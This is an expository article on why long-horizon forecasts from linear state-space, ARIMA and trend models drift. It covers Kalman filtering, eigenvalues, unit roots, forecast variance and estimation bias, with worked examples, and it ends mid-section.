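# Why long-horizon forecasts from linear state-space and trend models drift, and how mean reversion is used to counter it

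## State-space models, trends and forecasts many steps ahead

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's monthly sales or a pond's temperature every 15 minutes. Forecasters often extend a series with a linear model, in which the next value is a weighted sum of earlier values, or of a few hidden quantities such as a level and a slope, plus random noise. Linear models include straight trend lines, random walks, ARIMA models and the linear state-space models that engineers and statisticians run with the Kalman filter, an algorithm from 1960.

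These models need little computation and are easy to interpret, and they often work well a few steps ahead, but they are less dependable many steps ahead. Krupakar and Kandappan (2025), in *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis*, report that the standard linear methods have lost accuracy over longer horizons throughout some fifty years of use. In the same review's tests on electricity data, the error also rose steadily with the horizon for all but two of the neural networks. Models with a trend fail in a distinctive way, because their forecasts can leave the range of all past values of the series and keep moving away from it.

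Olympic sprinting is one example. Scientific American's *Data Trends Suggest Women Will Outrun Men in 2156* describes how times in the men's and women's 100 metres had been falling for decades when Andrew Tatem of the University of Oxford and his colleagues collected them in 2004. They fitted straight lines to the times and extended the lines to future Games. According to The Conversation's *Can the ultimate 100 m time be predicted*, the lines gave winning times for 2008 of 9.73 seconds for men and 10.57 for women. The actual times were 9.69 and 10.78, so the forecasts one Games ahead were good for men and passable for women.

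The women's line also gave 8.079 seconds for 2156, which implies a fall of about 0.017 seconds a year and a winning time of 10.30 in 2024. But the Olympic record after the 2024 Games was still the 10.61 that Elaine Thompson-Herah ran in 2021, so the gap between the predicted and actual winning times had grown from 0.21 seconds to at least 0.31. Science News' *World record speeds for two Olympics events have fallen over time* (2024) adds that the world records date from 2009 for men and 1988 for women. The line keeps falling at the same rate regardless, reaches zero around 2636 and then gives negative times.

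The forecast origin is the last date for which the forecaster has data (here 2004). The horizon, h, is the number of steps beyond the origin. Each step is one Games, so 2008 is h = 1 and 2024 is h = 5. In forecast drift, the gap between the point forecast (the single best guess) and the actual values widens as the horizon lengthens.

Forecast drift is easy to confuse with the drift term of a random walk, which is the constant average step. Nau uses "drift" in the second sense in *Notes on the random walk model*, where a random walk has drift if its steps have a non-zero mean. A model with a drift term can forecast well if the series climbs at that rate. A forecast can also drift when the model has no drift term. For example, if a series climbs by 2 a step and the forecaster uses a random walk without a drift term, the forecast falls behind by 2 more at every step.

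The other is the widening of prediction intervals, the ranges that forecasters put around a point forecast to express uncertainty. For a random walk, the interval widens with the horizon even when the model is exactly right, because future shocks accumulate. The interval is an estimate, made at the origin, of how far off the forecast might be, whereas forecast drift concerns how far off the path turns out to be, and a wider interval doesn't change the path. The interval is also an unreliable warning. The women's forecast for 2008 had a margin of 0.2 seconds and missed by 0.21. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that intervals tend to be too narrow, since forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to the old data suggests.

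### The state-space form and the Kalman filter

A state-space model puts a hidden state behind the observations. For a moving vehicle the state might hold position and speed, while the only measurement is a noisy reading of position. For a series with a trend, it holds a level and a slope. Two equations define the model:

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + w_t \qquad \text{(state equation)}$$

$$y_t = B\,x_t + e_t \qquad \text{(observation equation)}$$

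Here $x_t$ is the state at time t and $y_t$ is the observation. The transition matrix A moves the state one step forward, and B picks out the parts of the state that appear in the observation. The noise terms $w_t$ and $e_t$ have mean zero and covariances Q and R.

Since nobody observes the state directly, the forecaster has to estimate it. The Kalman filter does this by alternating two steps. It first predicts:

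$$\hat{x}_{t|t-1} = A\,\hat{x}_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad P_{t|t-1} = A\,P_{t-1|t-1}A^\top + Q$$

The subscript t|t−1 means "at time t, using data up to t−1", and P measures the uncertainty of the estimate. When the new observation arrives, the filter corrects:

$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - B\,\hat{x}_{t|t-1}), \qquad P_{t|t} = (I - K_tB)\,P_{t|t-1}$$

The bracket holds the latest forecast error, and the gain $K_t = P_{t|t-1}B^\top(B\,P_{t|t-1}B^\top + R)^{-1}$ sets how much of that error is added to the new estimate. With a single hidden level, the gain is P/(P + R). Suppose the prediction is 100 with variance 1, the measurement noise has variance 3, and the observation is 104. The gain is then 0.25, so the estimate moves to 101 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75. If the measurement were noisier, the gain would be smaller and the estimate would move less.

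Helske (2016), in *KFAS*, models yearly alcohol-related deaths among Finns aged 40 to 49 from 1969 to 2007 as a random walk with constant drift. The filter still revises its estimate of the drift as each year's figure arrives, ending at 0.84 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, with a standard error of 0.34. Early in the series, the predictions lag the data by about a year. The filter uses each error to adjust the next prediction, so errors have little chance to build up.

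### What happens when the data stop

At the forecast origin T this repair work ends. Dabrowski, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Mean Reversion in State Space Models*, forecast by running the prediction equations alone, each prediction serving as the input to the next. Saavedra, Bodin and Souto (2019), in *StateSpaceModels.jl*, describe the same procedure as treating future values as missing ones. With no measurement there is no forecast error to multiply by the gain, and the h-step forecast is

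$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = B\,A^h\,\hat{x}_{T|T}$$

So the whole path depends on the last corrected state and on the matrix A, applied h times. If the slope estimate at the origin is too steep, nothing later in the forecast will reveal it.

The comparison with missing data is useful because filters handle gaps rather well. Saavedra and colleagues simulated a rising series of 77 points, deleted points 10 to 20 and fitted a trend model, which followed the rise across the gap. However, the simulated series did follow a straight line, and the data resumed at point 21, whereas a forecast has no later data to constrain it.

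Dabrowski and colleagues show how large the difference can be, using dissolved oxygen, pH and temperature data from prawn ponds. In one experiment, they fitted the model, which ran in 15-minute steps, to three readings a day. Between readings, the filter usually had to predict no more than 34 steps, or eight and a half hours, without new data. The forecasts then ran for 1,000 to 1,200 steps. They were reasonable for about the first daily cycle, then moved away from the measurements as the true trend changed. The researchers deliberately started the forecasts near turning points, where extending a trend is most likely to go wrong, so the experiment is better evidence of why forecasts drift than of how large the error usually is.

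### The basic models

The table lists a few models that recur throughout the forecasting literature. $\varepsilon_t$, $e_t$, $w_t$ and $u_t$ are zero-mean noise, $\ell_t$ is the level and $b_t$ is the slope.

| Model | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ | The last value plus a random step; the forecast is the last value at every horizon |
| Random walk with a drift term | $y_t = c + y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ | The steps average c; the forecast is $y_T + hc$ |
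| AR(1), a first-order autoregression | $y_t = \mu + \varphi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$ | A share φ of the gap to the long-run mean μ survives each step |
| Straight line fitted to time | $y_t = a + bt + \varepsilon_t$ | One intercept and one slope for the whole history |
| Local level | $y_t = \ell_t + e_t$, $\;\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + w_t$ | A random walk behind measurement noise |
| Local linear trend | $y_t = \ell_t + e_t$, $\;\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + w_t$, $\;b_t = b_{t-1} + u_t$ | The level moves by the current slope, and the slope is itself a random walk |
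| ARIMA(p, d, q) | $y'_t = c + \varphi_1 y'_{t-1} + \dots + \varphi_p y'_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}$ | An autoregression with p lags and q past errors, on a series $y'$ that the forecaster has differenced d times |

Textbooks often write the same AR(1) model as $y_t = c + \varphi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where c = μ(1 − φ). The constant c therefore helps determine the mean in an AR(1), whereas in a random walk it is the drift term.

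In state-space form, the local linear trend has the level and slope as its state, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of A adds the slope to the level, and the second leaves the slope unchanged. Several of the other models are special cases of this one. *Predefined Trend Models*, a page in the manual for SAS's statistics software, explains that if the noise in both level and slope has zero variance, the trend is a fixed straight line. If only the slope noise is zero, the level follows a random walk with drift, which is the model Helske used for the Finnish deaths. ARIMA models also have a state-space form, with larger matrices.

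### Differencing, unit roots and mean reversion

The "d" in ARIMA refers to differencing, which matters a good deal for long forecasts. Differencing replaces a series with its step-to-step changes, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. Forecasters do it because many methods require a stationary series, one with a fixed mean and bounded variance. Forecasts of a stationary series settle at its mean, and its past average is a sensible guide to its future. Most raw series are not stationary, according to SAS's *ARIMA Procedure*, and differencing is the usual treatment for a trend.

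*ARIMA models*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, uses Google's 2015 share price as its example. The price wandered over the year, while its daily changes looked like noise around a constant. A test that starts by assuming stationarity rejected that assumption for the price (p ≤ 0.01) but not for the daily changes (p ≥ 0.1).

Forecasting the price still requires adding the predicted changes to the last price. The changes have a stable mean but their running total does not, so differencing simplifies the short-run model without giving the long-run level a mean to return to. The data also offer limited guidance on choosing d. OTexts cautions that different tests can give conflicting answers, that too much differencing creates false patterns, and that the usual criteria for comparing fitted models cannot be used to choose d, because each round of differencing changes the data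 from which they are calculated.

A running total of this kind has a unit root, which means that its transition matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and the effect of a shock is permanent. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks some direction of the state at each step.) In the AR(1), the eigenvalue is φ. If φ is 1, the model is a random walk, and a shock of 5 today raises the forecast for every future date by 5. If φ is 0.9, the same shock raises the next forecast by 4.5 and the one after by 4.05, and its effect eventually shrinks to almost zero.

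That second pattern is mean reversion, the tendency of a level, a slope or a combination of series to return to a long-run value. The pull coefficient φ is the share of the gap that remains after one step. Despite its name, a larger φ means a weaker pull. The AR(1) forecast shows the gap shrinking by the same factor each time:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = \mu + \varphi^h\,(y_T - \mu)$$

For φ between 0 and 1, the half-life is the number of steps in which half the gap closes:

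$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \varphi}$$

The gap between the forecast and the mean halves in 6.6 steps when φ = 0.9 and in 69 steps when φ = 0.99. When φ = 1, the gap never closes. Values of φ close to 1 therefore give similar forecasts one or two steps ahead but very different forecasts fifty steps ahead.

### A running example

Suppose that at the forecast origin the estimated level of a series is 100, its estimated slope is 2 per step, and its past average level is 90. A local linear trend forecasts a rise to 102 at the next step and 120 at the tenth. An AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and a long-run mean of 90, also starting from 100, forecasts a fall to 99 and 93.5 at the same steps. The gap between the forecasts grows from 3 at the first step, which ordinary noise could easily hide, to 26.5 at the tenth.

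## How a linear model extends its last level and slope

The two forecasts for the tenth step in the running example, 120 and 93.5, come from the same formula, $B A^h \hat{x}_{T|T}$, but differ because the two models have different transition matrices $A$. The eigenvalues of $A$ determine whether a forecast settles, stays flat, follows a line or explodes, and how fast its uncertainty grows.

### The forecast path as a sum of powers

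The forecast contains powers of A because future noise has mean zero, so each additional step multiplies the best guess of the state by A.

Multiplying by a matrix forty times is hard to picture. But along certain directions, the eigenvectors, the matrix only stretches or shrinks the state: if $Av = \lambda v$, then $A^h v = \lambda^h v$. When A has enough of these directions to make up any state, the forecaster can split the last state into them, $\hat{x}_{T|T} = a_1v_1 + \dots + a_nv_n$, and follow each part separately:

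$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = c_1\lambda_1^h + c_2\lambda_2^h + \dots + c_n\lambda_n^h, \qquad c_i = a_i\,Bv_i$$

The last state determines the weights $c_i$. The horizon affects only the powers of the eigenvalues, so the term with the largest absolute eigenvalue eventually dominates, unless its weight is zero.

A term that starts at 100 moves to 98, 100 or 102 after one step if its eigenvalue is 0.98, 1 or 1.02, and to 45, 100 or 221 after forty steps. A term with an eigenvalue between 0 and 1 therefore shrinks toward zero, a term with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 keeps its last value, and a term with an eigenvalue above 1 grows without limit. For negative eigenvalues, the same rule applies to the absolute value, but the term changes sign at every step.

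If all the eigenvalues of $A$ are below 1 in absolute value, $A^h$ shrinks towards a matrix of zeros as $h$ grows, and the last state's effect on the forecast fades. *Linear Innovations State Space Models*, a textbook chapter, gives this eigenvalue condition as sufficient for a stationary model. Only the largest absolute eigenvalue, known as the spectral radius, needs checking, and some forecasters constrain it when they estimate $A$.

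Many popular forecasting models violate this condition by design. Exponential smoothing methods, for instance, estimate a level, and often a slope, from averages that give less weight to older observations. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, explain that all exponential smoothing models are non-stationary. Those with neither a trend nor a seasonal pattern have one unit root, and those with an ordinary trend have two.

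Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which produce cycles. A pair of size $r$ contributes a wave whose height is proportional to $r^h$, so the wave fades if $r$ is below 1. *Modeling Long Cycles* (2020) gets such a pair from an autoregression with two lags. If $r$ is 0.95 and a full cycle takes 12 steps, each peak is 54 percent as high as the one before, so the forecast shows a few cycles and then flattens out.

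### Why a repeated unit root gives a straight line

The local linear trend needs separate treatment. Its matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice but only one eigenvector, the one for a pure level with no slope, so the forecaster can't split every state into eigenvectors. Taking powers directly is easy enough, though:

$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & h \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{y}_{T+h|T} = \hat{\ell}_T + h\,\hat{b}_T$$

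The h in the corner appears because each step adds the slope to the level again. Without that link, a repeated eigenvalue of 1 would not produce a trend in the forecasts. For example, two separate random walks also have the eigenvalue 1 twice, but their forecasts stay flat.

More generally, Pollock shows in *The Analytic Form of the Forecast Function* that a forecast equation with d unit roots produces a polynomial of degree d − 1 in the horizon, and that this polynomial dominates in the long run. *Basic Singular Spectrum Analysis and Forecasting with R* (2012) states that any series in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones is a sum of products of polynomials, exponentials and waves.

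In the running example, the forecast is therefore 100 + 2h, which gives 140 at h = 20 and 180 at h = 40. The past average of 90 does not appear in the formula. Old observations affect the forecast only through their remaining influence on the level and slope at the origin.

MathWorks' *Model Local Trends in Global Carbon Emissions*, a worked example for the company's statistics software, fits a local trend to 121 years of emissions and forecasts ten years ahead, assuming that current growth continues. The model's last two trend values are 9.96 and 10.00 billion tonnes. The forecast extends this last slope, rising by 0.04 billion tonnes a year to about 10.4 billion.

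However, the sample ends in the pandemic, when emissions fell. A second version of the model, fitted to the same data, adds terms that let emissions shift in 2020 and after two climate agreements, so the fall no longer has to count as a change in the trend. Its last two trend values are 10.75 and 11.10, which implies a slope of 0.35, almost nine times as steep as the first version's. Over ten years, the difference in slope alone would add up to about 3 billion tonnes.

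### What differencing does to an ARIMA forecast

ARIMA models follow the same rules, because each round of differencing puts one unit root into the model. The path that the forecasts approach as the horizon grows is the eventual forecast function. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, a post about forecasting in the statistics language R, lists the cases:

| Differences (d) | Without a constant | With a constant |
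|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to zero | Goes to the mean of the data |
| 1 | Goes to a fixed level that depends on the last few observations | Follows a line whose slope is the average past step |
| 2 | Follows a line whose level and slope depend on the last few observations | Follows a quadratic curve |

With d = 1 and no constant, the forecast can still move for a while before it flattens. Pollock works through a model in which a share φ of each step carries over into the next one. Its forecast is

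$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = c_1 + c_2\varphi^h, \qquad c_1 = \frac{y_T - \varphi\,y_{T-1}}{1-\varphi}, \qquad c_2 = -\frac{\varphi\,(y_T - y_{T-1})}{1-\varphi}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and φ. If the last two observations were 98 and 100 and φ is 0.9, the forecast rises to 101.8 at the next step and 111.7 at the tenth, and levels off at 118. Those two observations determine the final level, so a past average of 90 has no effect on it.

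Whether the constant helps or harms a long-horizon forecast depends on d. To recover the original series, the forecaster adds up the predicted changes once for each round of differencing. With d = 0 there is nothing to add up, and the constant only sets the mean. With d = 1 the constant is the drift term, and adding it up gives a line. With d = 2 it is a constant change in the slope, and adding it up twice gives a quadratic. If μ is the mean of the differenced series, the constant contributes $\mu t^d/d!$, which is μ, μt or μt²/2 for d = 0, 1 and 2.

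Suppose a forecaster adds a constant of 0.05 to a twice-differenced model of the running example. After h steps, the constant has added 0.05 × h(h + 1)/2 to the forecast. This is 0.05 at the first step, too small to notice, but 10.5 at the twentieth and 41 at the fortieth, which raises the forecast there from 180 to 221.

Forecasting software differs somewhat in when it drops the constant. The R-bloggers post calls a quadratic trend "particularly dangerous when forecasting", and the R function it describes allows no constant when d is above 1. Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure has a similar rule that also counts seasonal differences. The default in Oracle's *ARIMA Constants* is stricter and drops the constant after a single difference. That seems sensible for a series that wanders without direction, but the forecast for a steadily climbing series will flatten out and fall further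 behind at each step.

The choice of d therefore matters more at long horizons than almost any other choice in an ARIMA model. Hyndman and Khandakar recommend as few differences as possible, arguing that excess differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, though they acknowledge a contrary view. They also prefer tests that start by assuming no unit root, because the more common tests start by assuming one and tend to result in too many differences.

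### A line through the whole sample or the latest slope

A straight line fitted to time and a local linear trend both forecast a straight line, but their slopes come from different data. The Olympic sprint forecasts used the whole history. In exponential smoothing, as SAS's *Time Trend Models* explains, the trend depends mostly on recent observations. Lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark show the difference by refitting a line to only the ten latest points. The slope changes, and the prediction intervals widen because ten points give less precise estimates.

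Inder and Snyder (1997), in *Trend stability and structural change*, draw the local trend as a line tangent to a business cycle at the forecast origin. If the economy is in an upswing, the line keeps rising after the cycle has turned. A line through the whole sample averages over several cycles, so it avoids this mistake. But it can be far off if the growth rate changed halfway through the sample, or if the series moved to a new level and stayed there.

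Saligari and Snyder (1996), in *Trends, Lead Times and Forecasting*, compared the two on 14 annual series for the US economy, the longest starting in 1860. They added an intermediate model, the adaptive trend, which sets its level and slope by how well they predict several years ahead instead of one. They forecast each series from 27 successive origins.

A good fit one step ahead did not reliably indicate accurate long forecasts. One year ahead, the local trend had the lowest median error for 13 of the 14 series. Eighteen years ahead, it was best for only five, while the whole-sample line was best for another five and the adaptive trend for four. For the Standard & Poor's 500 share index, the local trend's errors on past data had less than a third of the variance of the adaptive trend's, but its median error 18 years ahead was 39 percent, compared with 7 percent for the adaptive trend.

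The result was the opposite for consumer prices. One year ahead, the whole-sample line was already off by 43 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the local trend. The local trend's error grew to 54 percent at 18 years but was still the smallest of all the models. These long-range results rest on only ten forecasts per series, from overlapping periods, so one unusual decade could have skewed them.

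Inder and Snyder compared a whole-sample line with AR(1) errors against a local trend on 51 non-seasonal series from a 1982 forecasting competition. The AR(1) errors make the line's forecasts start near the latest value and then return to the line. They expected this model to forecast better at long range. It did twelve months ahead, with a median error of 7.7 percent against 12.8 percent for the local trend, but on annual series six years ahead its error was 15.5 percent against 7.5 percent. Inder and Snyder concluded that many business and economic series may have no fixed long-term trend to return to. If so, a whole-sample line avoids the risk of extending a temporary slope but risks pulling forecasts back to a line that the series has left for good.

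### How fast the uncertainty grows

A future shock passes through the same matrix as the last state, so the eigenvalues also control the width of prediction intervals. Let $\psi_j$ be the effect that a shock of size 1 still has after j steps. Course notes from Lancaster University give the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead as

$$V_h = \sigma^2\,(1 + \psi_1^2 + \psi_2^2 + \dots + \psi_{h-1}^2)$$

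where σ² is the variance of one shock. In an AR(1), a share φ of the shock survives each step, so $\psi_j = \varphi^j$ and the sum is

$$V_h = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}$$

The forecast error variance of a stationary first-order autoregression with coefficient φ never exceeds σ²/(1 − φ²), which is 5.3 times the variance of a single shock when φ = 0.9. In a random walk, every shock weight $\psi_j$ is 1, so the variance h steps ahead is hσ². The standard deviation then grows with the square root of the horizon, and Nau points out that a forecast interval four steps ahead is twice as wide as an interval one step ahead.

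The local linear trend has noise in the level and noise in the slope, with variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. Each level shock moves the level once and for all. A slope shock moves it by 1 after one step, by 2 after two steps and by k after k steps. If the forecaster knows the starting state exactly, the variance of the level h steps ahead is

$$V_h = h\,\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_u^2\,\big(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + (h-1)^2\big) = h\,\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_u^2\,\frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6}$$

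For large $h$ the slope part is close to $\sigma_u^2h^3/3$, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about eight. Saligari and Snyder's formula for a version of the model in which a single shock moves both level and slope also grows cubically. Quantargo's *sts_local_linear_trend*, a manual page for another software package, warns that the model can give very uncertain forecasts because uncertainty about the slope compounds quickly.

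The table applies these formulas to the running example, with a level-noise variance of 1 and a slope-noise variance of 0.04. The AR(1) and random-walk shocks have variance 1. The figures leave out measurement noise, which would add the same amount at every horizon.

| Horizon | AR(1): forecast | AR(1): standard deviation | Random walk: forecast | Random walk: standard deviation | Local linear trend: forecast | Local linear trend: standard deviation |
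|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 102 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 93.5 | 2.2 | 100 | 3.2 | 120 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 91.2 | 2.3 | 100 | 4.5 | 140 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 90.1 | 2.3 | 100 | 6.3 | 180 | 29.4 |

The three models have the same forecast variance one step ahead. Forty steps ahead, slope noise accounts for 822 of the local linear trend model's total variance of 862, even though its variance per step is one twenty-fifth that of the level noise.

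The forecast's uncertainty therefore depends heavily on whether the slope is noisy. Inder and Snyder often found that the best estimate of the slope's response to shocks was zero, and fixing it at zero made little difference to the accuracy of their point forecasts. In the running example, removing the slope noise would leave the forecast at 180 but cut the standard deviation from 29.4 to 6.3.

At the other extreme, a straight line fitted to time has the same forecast error variance at every horizon if the line itself is known, according to teaching notes from Southern Methodist University. The notes add that most economists find the resulting forecast intervals too optimistic, because actual values fall outside the 95 percent range much more than 5 percent of the time, especially at long horizons.

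All these variances assume that the forecaster knows the model's coefficients. *Forecasting*, a chapter of the textbook *Time Series Analysis*, makes the same assumption, arguing that estimation errors do little harm unless the sample is small.

### A wide interval around an implausible path

A model's central forecast can be reasonable even when its interval is far too wide. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, forecast the S&P 500 for 360 days from five years of daily closing values. He used a local linear trend and a variant whose slope returns to a long-run rate. The central paths were similar, but the local linear trend's intervals were implausibly wide, with a small chance that the index would fall almost to zero. The variant's intervals were closer to the variation in the past data.

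In the running example, the 95 percent interval at the fortieth step runs from about 122 to 238. If the local linear trend is the right model, that width correctly reflects the uncertainty. The slope is as likely to steepen as to flatten, and after forty steps it has an expected value of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The straight line to 180 is the average of the possible paths, hardly any of which are straight themselves.

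But the forecaster may also know that the series has stayed near 90 for decades and that every earlier climb faded. In that case, the slope is more likely to flatten than to steepen, so 180 is too high as a best guess. The local linear trend model can't represent this because its slope noise is symmetric around zero. Raising the variance of that noise from 0.04 to 0.2 would widen the interval to 54–306, which includes the old average of 90, but the point forecast would still be 180. A manager who orders stock from the point forecast would still order twice the usual amount.

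## How small estimation errors grow with the horizon

The forecast of 180 in the running example uses an estimated slope of 2. If the true slope were 1.7, this error alone would make the forecast 0.3 too high one step ahead and 12 too high forty steps ahead. The variance formulas for the basic models do not include this error.

### Errors in a slope or drift term

An error of δ in the slope adds hδ to the forecast h steps ahead. In Helske's model of the Finnish deaths, a drift term that was off by one standard error (0.34) would put the forecast off by 3.4 deaths per 100,000 people after ten years and 6.8 after twenty.

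For a random walk with a drift term c, the effect on the variance has an exact formula. The forecaster estimates c as the average past step:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t - y_{t-1}) = \frac{y_T - y_1}{T-1}$$

The observations in between cancel out. The forecast therefore extends a line drawn through the first and last observations, as lecture slides in the University of New Mexico's *3a toolbox* point out. Each past step is c plus a shock with variance σ², so the average of T − 1 steps has variance σ²/(T − 1). The forecast error is

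$$y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h|T} = (\varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h}) + h\,(c - \hat c)$$

The future shocks are independent of the past ones that went into $\hat c$, so the two variances add up:

$$V_h = \sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{T-1}\right)$$

With 50 past steps and σ² = 1, future shocks contribute 10 to the forecast variance at the tenth step, and estimating the drift adds 2. At the fiftieth step, each contributes 50, because the horizon is then as long as the history. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* compares two functions in the same R package that can both fit this model, and only one of them includes the drift uncertainty in its prediction intervals.

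Measuring the series more often doesn't reduce the forecast error that comes from estimating the average step. Monthly data have twelve times as many steps as yearly data, but the horizon also has twelve times as many steps and each shock has a twelfth of the variance, so this error stays the same. Only a longer history reduces it, and only if the average step was the same throughout.

### A straight line or a random walk

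A straight line fitted to time has a slope error too. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derive its forecast variance for a trend-stationary series, one that fluctuates around a fixed line:

$$V_h \approx \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{4}{T} + \frac{12h}{T^2} + \frac{12h^2}{T^3}\right)$$

With T = 50, this variance is 1.14σ² at the tenth step and 1.56σ² at the fiftieth. This formula and the one for the random walk both contain h², so with estimated coefficients both variances eventually grow with the square of the horizon. Sampson (1991) drew attention to this in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*.

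The choice between the two models can still matter in the long run. Clements and Hendry argue that Sampson's result requires the sample to stay the same size while the horizon goes to infinity. Even then, if both models have the same shock variance and T = 50, the random walk's variance approaches 208 times the line's.

They also object to judging each model on data that suit it, since a real series follows at most one of them. Their formulas give different results when both models are fitted to the same series. With 50 observations, a random walk fitted to a series that really follows a line has 1.9 times the line's mean squared error one step ahead and 3.8 times at the fiftieth step. A line fitted to a true random walk ignores where the series is now, so it has 7.7 times the random walk's mean squared error one step ahead, but only 1.3 times at the fiftieth step.

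Fitting the wrong model also distorts the estimate of uncertainty. In Clements and Hendry's simulations with 100 observations, fitting a line to a random walk gave a standard error for the slope about a twelfth of the true value. This probably explains some of the overly narrow intervals that economists complain about. Fitting a random walk to data around a line gave a standard error about ten times too large.

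The correct model can forecast worse than a simpler one if it has more coefficients to estimate. In one set of simulations, the series followed a linear trend, and 90 percent of each deviation from the trend carried over to the next step. With fewer than 50 observations, a random walk with one estimated coefficient forecast better than the correct model, which had three. However, Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, found that testing for a unit root before deciding whether to difference routinely gave more accurate forecasts than differencing every series.

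### Coefficients raised to the power h

An error in a coefficient compounds with each forecast step. If the true eigenvalue is 1, an estimate of 0.98 makes the forecast 2 percent too low one step ahead and 64 percent too low fifty steps ahead. An estimate of 1.02 makes it 169 percent too high fifty steps ahead.

Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, writes the error from a first-order autoregression whose coefficient is off by δ as

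$$\big(\varphi^h - (\varphi+\delta)^h\big)\,y_T$$

and describes the result as exponential divergence. That is true if the estimate is above 1. But if the true and estimated coefficients are both between 0 and 1, both powers shrink to zero, so the error grows for a while and then fades. With a true φ of 0.95 and an estimate of 0.90, the error is 5 percent of the starting distance from the mean after one step, 26 percent after thirteen and 7 percent after fifty.

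*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general rule. Iterating a model multiplies the variance of its one-step estimates by a factor that depends on how sensitive the h-step coefficients are to the one-step ones. In an AR(1), the h-step coefficient is φ^h, and a small error in φ changes it by about hφ^(h−1) times that error. For φ = 0.95, this multiplier is about 7.5 at the twentieth step and 4 at the fiftieth. For φ = 1, it is h, the same as for a slope error.

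Moreira tested how the number of steps affects accuracy on 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services. Each forecast covered one year, divided into anywhere from one annual step to 365 daily steps. Holt-Winters, an exponential smoothing method with a slope and a seasonal pattern, missed the year's total by 426 percent with daily data, while a linear regression missed by 16 to 17 percent at every frequency. The number of steps can't fully explain this, because repeating the last value missed by 24 percent with daily data and 26 percent with monthly data. A more likely cause is that Holt-Winters estimated its slope from too few days and then extended it over 365. The test also used only one dataset.

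### Why short samples exaggerate mean reversion

Estimates of φ tend to be too low in short samples. A series that reverts slowly can spend a whole sample on one side of its true mean. The forecaster doesn't know that mean and has to use the sample average, which the series must cross, so the series seems to return to its mean faster than it really does. Fitting a trend line makes this bias worse because the line follows the data even more closely than the average does.

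*On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR Models* (Van Giersbergen, 2004) gives approximate formulas for the bias. The table applies them to a true φ of 0.95, which has a half-life of 13.5 steps, and a sample of 50.

| Fitted AR(1) | Approximate bias | Average estimate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept (known mean) | −2φ/T | 0.912 | 7.5 |
| With an intercept | −(1 + 3φ)/T | 0.873 | 5.1 |
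| With an intercept and a trend | −(2 + 4φ)/T | 0.834 | 3.8 |

These figures are rough, since the true bias can differ substantially from the formulas when φ is close to 1. Starting from 100 with a mean of 90, the true φ gives a forecast of 96.0 at the tenth step, while the average estimate with an intercept gives 92.6. So estimation error can make a forecast return to the mean too quickly as well as wander too far from it. (A shift in the long-run mean can have the opposite effect and push the estimate of φ toward 1.)

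Correcting the bias usually improves point forecasts only slightly. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) reports simulations in which the bias had little effect on point forecasts but made the prediction intervals too narrow beyond the first step. The example above shows why. A series with φ = 0.95 and a shock variance of 1 is typically only about 3.2 away from its mean, so the bias increases the typical error at the tenth step by about 9 percent. But at very long horizons, the estimated model gives a forecast error standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 3.2. The bias affects the point forecast more when the series starts unusually far from its mean, as in the running example.

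Correction also risks pushing φ above 1. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) notes that corrected estimates can fall outside the stationary range. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior (no initial preference among values of φ) may not make the correction, because the uncorrected estimate is already a good summary of the sample, as Marcet and Jarocinski (2020) point out. But Koop, Osiewalski and Steel show in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models* that priors with little effect on the estimates can have a large effect on long-horizon forecasts.

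### Forecasts that start at a turning point

A slope estimate can be accurate for the past and still be wrong for the future. Exponential smoothing with a trend updates its level and slope like this:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

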